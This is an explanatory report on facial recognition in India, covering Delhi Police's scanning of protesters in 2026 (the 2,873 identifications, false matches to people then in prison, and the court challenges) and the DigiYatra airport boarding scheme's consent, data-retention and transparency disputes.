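About 25,000 police cameras across Delhi feed into the city's network, according to IFF figures cited by The News Minute, and Shah opened a new command centre for them in February 2026. *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026) cites police sources who said they had placed four facial recognition units at the protest's entry and exit points to look for wanted criminals, absconders and history-sheeters.

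### Which database?

That month, Pahwa wrote about the protest in The Quint. In *Protest Surveillance*, he asks which database police were matching faces against and argues that they must account for what happens after a camera records a face. His facts about the equipment come from Decode and IFF. He concedes that it was unclear what one officer's smart glasses could do, but has "little doubt" that police were recording videos to run facial recognition on students. He also objects to the government's statement in court that police always record protests, because he knows of no public procedure for doing so.

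Officials have given very different figures for the size of the facial recognition database used by police in Delhi. In 2025 a senior officer put it at over 20,000 known criminals, while reports on that year's Independence Day security put it at around 300,000 records, according to The News Minute. Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project* gives about 350,000. The figures may describe different databases, and outsiders cannot estimate the error rate without knowing which one police searched.

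In 2026 police sources told Mehrotra that the system compared faces only with the force's own records and had no access to Aadhaar. In 2020 Shah had described police using a wider set of records, including driving licence and voter card photographs.

### The 2,873 people

On 27 July police sources told reporters that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records. Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that Delhi Police repeated the figure in an August affidavit to the Supreme Court. The police said the system did not create or keep profiles of everyone present, that it held data only on people accused of serious offences, and that 92 of those identified had more than 10 cases each.

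To find a known face in a crowd, the software has to turn every face it detects into a template and compare it with the database, so the claim about profiles can be true only of what police store. Deleting the templates that match nothing would make the system considerably less intrusive, and would be the best argument that it is proportionate. But BOOM observed that nobody had said what happens to those scans.

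The claim about serious offences is also doubtful. Patrika (2026), a Hindi news outlet, reproduces the breakdown that police gave the court:

| Alleged offence | People |
|---|---|
| Murder | 101 |
| Attempted murder | 62 |
| Robbery, including by gangs | 284 |
| Rape | 61 |
| Child sexual offences (POCSO Act) | 6 |
| Sexual harassment of women | 25 |
| Weapons | 229 |
| Snatching | 135 |
| Kidnapping | 19 |
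| Drugs | 67 |
| Other offences | 1,884 |
| Total | 2,873 |

Almost two-thirds of the people in the table are in the "other" row, which could include serious or fairly minor crimes. According to Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’*, police said a special team would examine only people with serious past offences, including murder, attempted murder, gang robbery, rape and child sexual offences. These five offences account for at most 514 people in the table, or 18%.

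### People who were in jail

The Indian Express then checked police, jail and court records for 205 of the people on the list, all of them accused of murder, attempted murder, rape or child sexual offences. At least 25 were in prison when the system placed them at Jantar Mantar, and 17 of those 25 were accused of murder. Patrika and Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary for civil service exam candidates, both repeat the finding. A filing error or a prisoner's temporary release could explain some of the 25, but a false match is the more obvious explanation for most.

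The 25 are about 0.9% of the 2,873. This is a minimum, because the newspaper checked only 205 people and because jail records can reveal a false match only if the person wrongly named was in jail. Among the 205 the share is about 12%, but that rate may not hold for the whole list, since people accused of murder or rape are more likely than others to be in custody.

A hypothetical example illustrates how many errors a jail check could miss. Suppose half the people in the database who faced such charges were in prison, and false matches were equally likely for prisoners and people outside. The 25 false matches to prisoners would then imply about 25 more to people outside, for a total of about 50 among the 205 the newspaper checked. If only a quarter were in prison, the total would be about 100.

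Police say they will not act on a face match alone and will first check in the field whether the person was there. That is the right rule, but according to Civilsdaily they have set no standard or timetable for the checks. The government also relied on the list in court before police had finished checking it.

NDTV's *Face Scan Done, Cops Now Zero In On Delhi Protesters* links the 2,873 to CCTV footage from 20 to 22 July, but police told the court that the identifications ran from 20 to 26 July. The system flagged all 25 prisoners between 24 and 26 July, 21 of them on the 25th. Even a correct match from those days would be evidence only that someone was at the sit-in after the clashes of 20 and 22 July, not that he took part in them.

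### The court cases

Aishe Ghosh, a former president of the students' union at Jawaharlal Nehru University, went to the Delhi High Court on 15 July. Ghosh complained that police filmed protesters while they ate, rested and sought medical help, and threatened to send the pictures to their parents and universities. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, appearing for the police, called the petition "luxury litigation" and said that police routinely record protests and that protesters film themselves. His answer did not address matching the faces in the film to police files. The court asked whether any standard procedure governed policing at protest sites.

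A.A. Rahim, a member of the upper house from the Communist Party of India (Marxist), took the wider question to the Supreme Court on 28 July. He also named the companies behind the vehicles and the AjnaLens glasses as respondents. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reports that he wants the court to declare indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful assemblies unconstitutional, and to restrain it until Parliament passes a law. He is also asking for disclosure of the databases and vendor contracts, and for people to be able to see and delete their data.

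The legal basis for Delhi's system is a police order of 9 June 2022. BOOM describes it as covering missing children, unidentified bodies and serious crime, which would not include screening a protest. The Home Ministry has said it covers "suspected individuals or known criminals", according to The News Minute, and that could include looking for offenders in a crowd. Either way, it is an internal order, and *Puttaswamy* requires a law. The order also came after the 2019 rally, the 2020 riots and the Jahangirpuri arrests.

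On 1 September the Supreme Court closed the criminal cases that police across the country had opened over the protests between 20 and 25 July. *Supreme Court Quashes FIRs Across Country Over Student Protests; Bars Future FIRs* (Jain, LiveLaw, 2026) reports one exception, which allows Delhi Police to pursue one new case against the 2,873. Mehta said it would concern only bodily harm and damage to property. Vrinda Grover, a lawyer in the case, objected that police had placed these people at the site but had not tied them to any offence. According to Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India*, Chief Justice Surya Kant said, "We don't say they are offenders," and ordered police to file the list. The Express published its jail findings within days of the order.

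The court has yet to rule on whether the scanning itself was lawful. On 3 November it issued notice on a plea against facial surveillance at designated protest sites, formally calling on the other side to respond. At that hearing, Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked what privacy a person can reasonably expect in a public place, as Jain (2026) reports in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?*. *Puttaswamy* partly supports the petitioners, because the lead opinion held that people do not surrender their privacy merely by being in public, but the judges did not have to decide whether police may identify everyone who comes to a protest.

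## DigiYatra at airports, 2017 to 2026

DigiYatra, at least on paper, scans only the faces of air passengers who sign up, whereas police in Delhi and Hyderabad have scanned people's faces without asking them. Jayant Sinha, then the junior civil aviation minister, launched the scheme on 8 June 2017 to make air travel paperless, according to *The dangers of DigiYatra & facial recognition enabled paperless air travel* by Panoptic, an IFF project. The ministry announced a policy on 4 October 2018. The Digi Yatra Foundation, the company that runs the central platform, dates from 20 February 2019.

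In August 2020 MediaNama reporter Soumyarendra Barik wrote that AirAsia India passengers at Bengaluru could choose to prove their identity with a face scan. In April 2022 MediaNama's Aihik Sur reported the ministry's plan to bring face-scan boarding to major airports by 2023, and noted that critics found the policy behind it "wide and vague". The service opened at Delhi, Bengaluru and Varanasi on 1 December 2022.

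### One passenger's journey

A passenger flying from Delhi to Kolkata first downloads the DigiYatra app, verifies her identity through Aadhaar and adds a photograph of her face. The app stores a verifiable credential, which is a digitally signed record, in a wallet on her phone. An airport can check the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the record, without looking her up in a central database. Before the flight, she scans her boarding pass into the app, which sends her credentials to the departure airport, according to The Tatva's *Passenger Data via Digi Yatra Not Used for Tax Checks, Confirms Govt*.

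A passenger scans the barcode on her boarding pass at the terminal entrance, and a camera then checks her face, according to Rediff's *Digi Yatra App*. She can also use the face scan at security and the boarding gate.

The airport later deletes a passenger's data, but the Ministry of Civil Aviation has described the deadline inconsistently. In a February 2023 press release, it said the system purges data within 24 hours of the flight. *Digi Yatra Central Ecosystem* (2024), the ministry's written answer to the upper house of Parliament, says "after 24 hours". Read literally, the 2024 wording sets a minimum time before deletion instead of a maximum.

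The entrance check is verification. The system gets the passenger's claimed name from the barcode, so it needs to compare her with only one stored face. *Responsible AI for All* (2023), a paper from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, likewise describes "facial verification technology" for checking identities and tickets. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy wrote the paper, and NITI Aayog disclaims responsibility for its findings.

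The later checkpoints are less clear, because the paper also says the scheme uses both facial recognition and facial verification at different points. If a gate reads a face without a boarding pass, it has to search all the faces passengers have shared with the airport, which is identification. If an airport held 20,000 such faces and the software's false match rate were one in a million per comparison, about one search in 50 would produce a false match.

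In January 2026 NDTV reported that DigiYatra had mistaken identical twins for one person at Mumbai airport. Either kind of check could make that error.

### MediaNama's RTI request

MediaNama filed an RTI request about DigiYatra with the civil aviation ministry, and the reply became public in March 2023. The Wire's *Digi Yatra Not Under RTI as Run by a Private Non-Profit Body* and Biometric Update's *India’s government says Digi Yatra biometric system not covered under information law* relayed the story. Both quote the reply but do not list MediaNama's questions. Biometric Update adds that MediaNama was concerned about the large-scale collection of passengers' faces and about errors in matching them.

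The ministry answered that the Foundation, "a non-profit body of participating airports", was carrying out the project. It said that the information "may be available" with the Foundation, but that the Foundation did not come under the RTI Act. MediaNama objected that the government itself called DigiYatra a ministry initiative and had circulated it as national policy since 2018.

This refusal went further than the one Delhi Police gave IFF. The police relied on an exemption, which a requester can challenge. The Foundation has no duty even to give a reason if the Act does not cover it.

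Pahwa publicised the reply, and civil aviation minister Jyotiraditya Scindia answered him on 15 March. BOOM quotes Scindia's assurance that passengers' data stayed on their phones and that "no data is being collected or stored". He did not address the RTI Act. His assurance was also too broad, because the ministry itself says passengers send their data to the airport, which keeps it for about a day.

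### Is the Foundation a public authority?

In February 2024 V.K. Singh, then a junior civil aviation minister, told the upper house that the Foundation was a not-for-profit company under Section 8 of the Companies Act and "hence" outside the RTI Act. But a Section 8 company can still be a public authority under the RTI Act. The IT ministry's Digital India Corporation, for example, is a Section 8 company and answers RTI requests.

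Singh made the point even less clear the same day. In the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Privacy Policy of DigiYatra* (2024), another member asked whether DigiYatra was outside the RTI Act and exempt from security audits. Singh replied "No, Sir" and then discussed only the audits.

The ministry has a better argument on ownership. The Airports Authority of India, a public body, holds 26% of the Foundation, and the companies that run the Delhi, Mumbai, Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Cochin airports hold the other 74%, according to the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Digi Yatra FRT Data* (2024). The Authority also owns 26% of each of the companies that run the Delhi and Mumbai airports, which raises the public's total share, though probably to less than half.

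Government control is harder to judge. The government wrote the DigiYatra policy, the aviation regulator issued guidelines in April 2022, and ministers answer for the scheme in Parliament. But in *Thalappalam Service Cooperative Bank v State of Kerala* (2013), the Supreme Court held that control must be substantial, and that supervising or regulating a body is not enough. Outlook Business' *Digi Yatra App Has Always Been Under Our Full Control* reports that the digital rights group Access Now has criticised the scheme because five airports control the Foundation while the Authority has only a minority stake. If Access Now is right about this, it supports the ministry's legal position.

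The Supreme Court has been more generous to requesters on finance, holding in *DAV College Trust v Director of Public Instructions* (2019) that public funding can be "substantial" even when it is less than half of a body's money. The Airports Authority awarded the contracts for face-scan boarding at Kolkata, Pune, Vijayawada and Varanasi, according to Aviation World's *Digi Yatra to be implemented at four more airports by March 2023*. But that spending equipped airports and does not show that public money keeps the Foundation running. The accounts that the Foundation must file with the companies registrar would be better evidence.

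On this evidence the Foundation is probably not publicly owned, so a requester would have to show that the government controls or finances it. As of December 2026, no ruling on its status has surfaced. A similar dispute over one of its shareholders, Mumbai's airport company, has lasted for years. The company told a requester in February 2008 that it was not a public authority, and the Central Information Commission decided his complaint in May 2011. In December 2019 the commission was again hearing arguments about the company, and the complainant pointed out that the Act does not define "substantial funding", according to a record on the legal database Indian Kanoon.

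Requesters can also avoid the question of whether the Act covers the Foundation by asking the ministry, the aviation regulator or the Airports Authority for their own files on DigiYatra. All three are public authorities, so the Act covers those files, subject to the usual exemptions. IFF tried this in Panoptic's *RTI to Ministry of Civil Aviation on DigiYatra Foundation*, requesting any legal opinion on forming the Foundation, details of the consortium and copies of tenders. The ministry's reply to MediaNama referred to what the Foundation might hold, which does not account for the ministry's own records.

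### Did passengers agree?

From January 2024, passengers complained that airport staff were enrolling them without clear consent. The India Forum's *Digi Yatra* (2024) describes reports that staff coerced and deceived people into signing up. When Saket Gokhale, a member of the upper house, raised the complaints, Scindia replied that the scheme was "purely voluntary" and that staff had instructions to collect data only with consent, according to Editorji's *Digi Yatra purely voluntary; data collection requires passenger consent*.

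In July 2024 SFLC.in wrote to the ministry and the aviation regulator, saying that passengers still reported being forced to enrol or being enrolled without their knowledge, and that those who opted out struggled to find gates without DigiYatra. The next month the ministry again told Parliament that the scheme was voluntary and that airports had publicised this.

The ministry described the rule, while passengers complained that staff did not follow it. Press reports cannot establish how common this was, but the rule does not protect passengers when staff ignore it. The shortage of ordinary gates is a separate problem. Even if nobody is forced to enrol, a passenger who refuses may have to choose between a long queue and a face scan if most lanes are for DigiYatra.

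The Vidhi paper said in 2023 that facial recognition should never become mandatory and that efficiency alone should not justify its use. The main benefits the government claims for DigiYatra are shorter queues and less paperwork.

### Storage, audits and access by the state

Keeping credentials on phones improves security, because a thief who broke into the Foundation's servers should not find a national collection of passengers' faces. But others can still hold the data even with "no central storage". The scheme handled about 70 million journeys between December 2024 and November 2026, or roughly 100,000 a day. If airports keep each passenger's data for a day after departure, together they hold data on about 100,000 people at any moment.

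Outsiders also have to trust that the system works as the ministry says. The Internet Freedom Foundation complains in a guide for passengers that the DigiYatra Foundation does not publish its security audits. Singh told Parliament that agencies approved by CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, audit and certify DigiYatra's processes, and the DigiYatra Foundation has said it holds the required certificate, according to NDTV's *Personal Data Absolutely Safe, Info Stored Only In User's Phone*. A certificate is some evidence of security, but it does not show what the auditors tested, whether they checked that airports delete the data, or how often the gates match the wrong person.

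IFF also argues that DigiYatra's privacy policy could let the Foundation and third parties use data for unrelated purposes without explicit consent. The Income Tax Department dismissed a rumour that tax authorities would use DigiYatra data to catch evaders, and the civil aviation ministry said it did not share passenger data with tax authorities.

The Foundation's chief executive, Suresh Khadakbhavi, has made a broader denial, telling the news agency PTI that the Foundation has no passenger data and that the data exists only on the user's phone. If so, the Foundation has nothing to hand over, but airports still hold copies until they delete them. The data protection law has exemptions for investigations and for agencies that the government names, which would make it easier for the state to use those copies. A short and reliable deletion period therefore matters more than a promise not to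 share the data.

### The new app and the first vendor

In spring 2024 the original DigiYatra app stopped working without notice, and users had to download a new one, according to Business Today's *Digi Yatra forces users to move to a new app without notice* (2024). On 3 April MediaNama's Simone Lobo reported that nobody had clarified whether users' data on the old app was safe.

Attention turned to Dataevolve, the scheme's first technology vendor. According to Rediff, the Foundation said that it had always had full control of the app and that Dataevolve had handled "only the billing account and management".

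Gokhale asked in Parliament why DigiYatra had replaced the app, whether the old one had sent data to a private company's servers, and whether any company still held that data. In the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *New Version of Digi Yatra App* (2024), junior minister Murlidhar Mohol replied that the Foundation had changed the app's package name, and that the Google and Apple stores require a new app when that happens. This explanation is technically sound, because a package name is an app's permanent identifier on a phone. But Mohol did not say why the name had to change. Developers often include their company's name in it, which would be a reason to change it after parting with a vendor.

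Mohol denied that any company held passenger data, saying the system is designed not to store it centrally. Dataevolve's access rights and an audit of the old servers would be stronger evidence than the design of how the app actually worked.

### The airport security data centre

In June 2026 the Central Industrial Security Force (CISF), the paramilitary force that guards 73 civil airports, proposed a "data fusion centre" in Delhi. Its director general, Praveer Ranjan, said the centre would link the facial recognition systems of major airports and that the force also planned to integrate about 150,000 CCTV cameras at the sites it protects. The Home Ministry was considering the proposal, according to The Siasat Daily's *CISF to integrate facial recognition data from major airports* (2026). No decision has been reported since.

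Neither news agency report on the plan establishes that it includes DigiYatra data. PTI's report, which The Siasat Daily carried, does not mention DigiYatra. ANI's *CISF Data Fusion Centre for Airport Security in Delhi* (2026) says the centre will "build upon such initiatives", which could mean a technical link or only a similar aim.

What data the centre would receive depends on which systems Ranjan meant. If he meant security cameras that look for wanted people, passengers' DigiYatra credentials might never reach the centre, but the cameras would also scan people who had declined to enrol. If he also meant the DigiYatra gates, the centre could receive passengers' data before the airports deleted it. The government could then no longer say that passengers share their data only with the departure airport. ANI quotes unnamed experts who expect the centre to identify threats in real time, which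 is a different task from checking a passenger against her own boarding pass.

### Growth and the international trials

DigiYatra has grown quickly. It had nearly 5 million users in April 2024, and over 8 million users and 40 million journeys by December, according to the Ministry of Civil Aviation. Lalitha (2026), in *Centre starts DigiYatra trial runs for international flyers in seven cities*, reports over 26.5 million users and 110 million journeys across 39 airports. Another 25 domestic airports are due to get the system in 2027. These totals are some evidence that passengers find the scheme useful, but they do not separate people who chose it from people signed up by staff.

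On 1 November 2026 the ministry announced trials for international passengers at Delhi, Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Cochin, Mumbai, Chennai and Amritsar. The trials are due to run until the end of December and are open to Indian citizens with e-passports on selected Air India and IndiGo flights. A passenger scans the printed code in the passport, holds the passport to her phone so the app can read its chip, and takes a selfie. The app then stores a passport-based credential in the same wallet.

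The trials cover terminal entry, security and boarding gates, but the ministry's list does not include immigration. Prokerala's *Digi Yatra trials for international passengers begin at 7 airports* (2026) reports that passengers must still carry their travel documents. The ministry says it will use passengers' feedback to plan a wider rollout in 2027.
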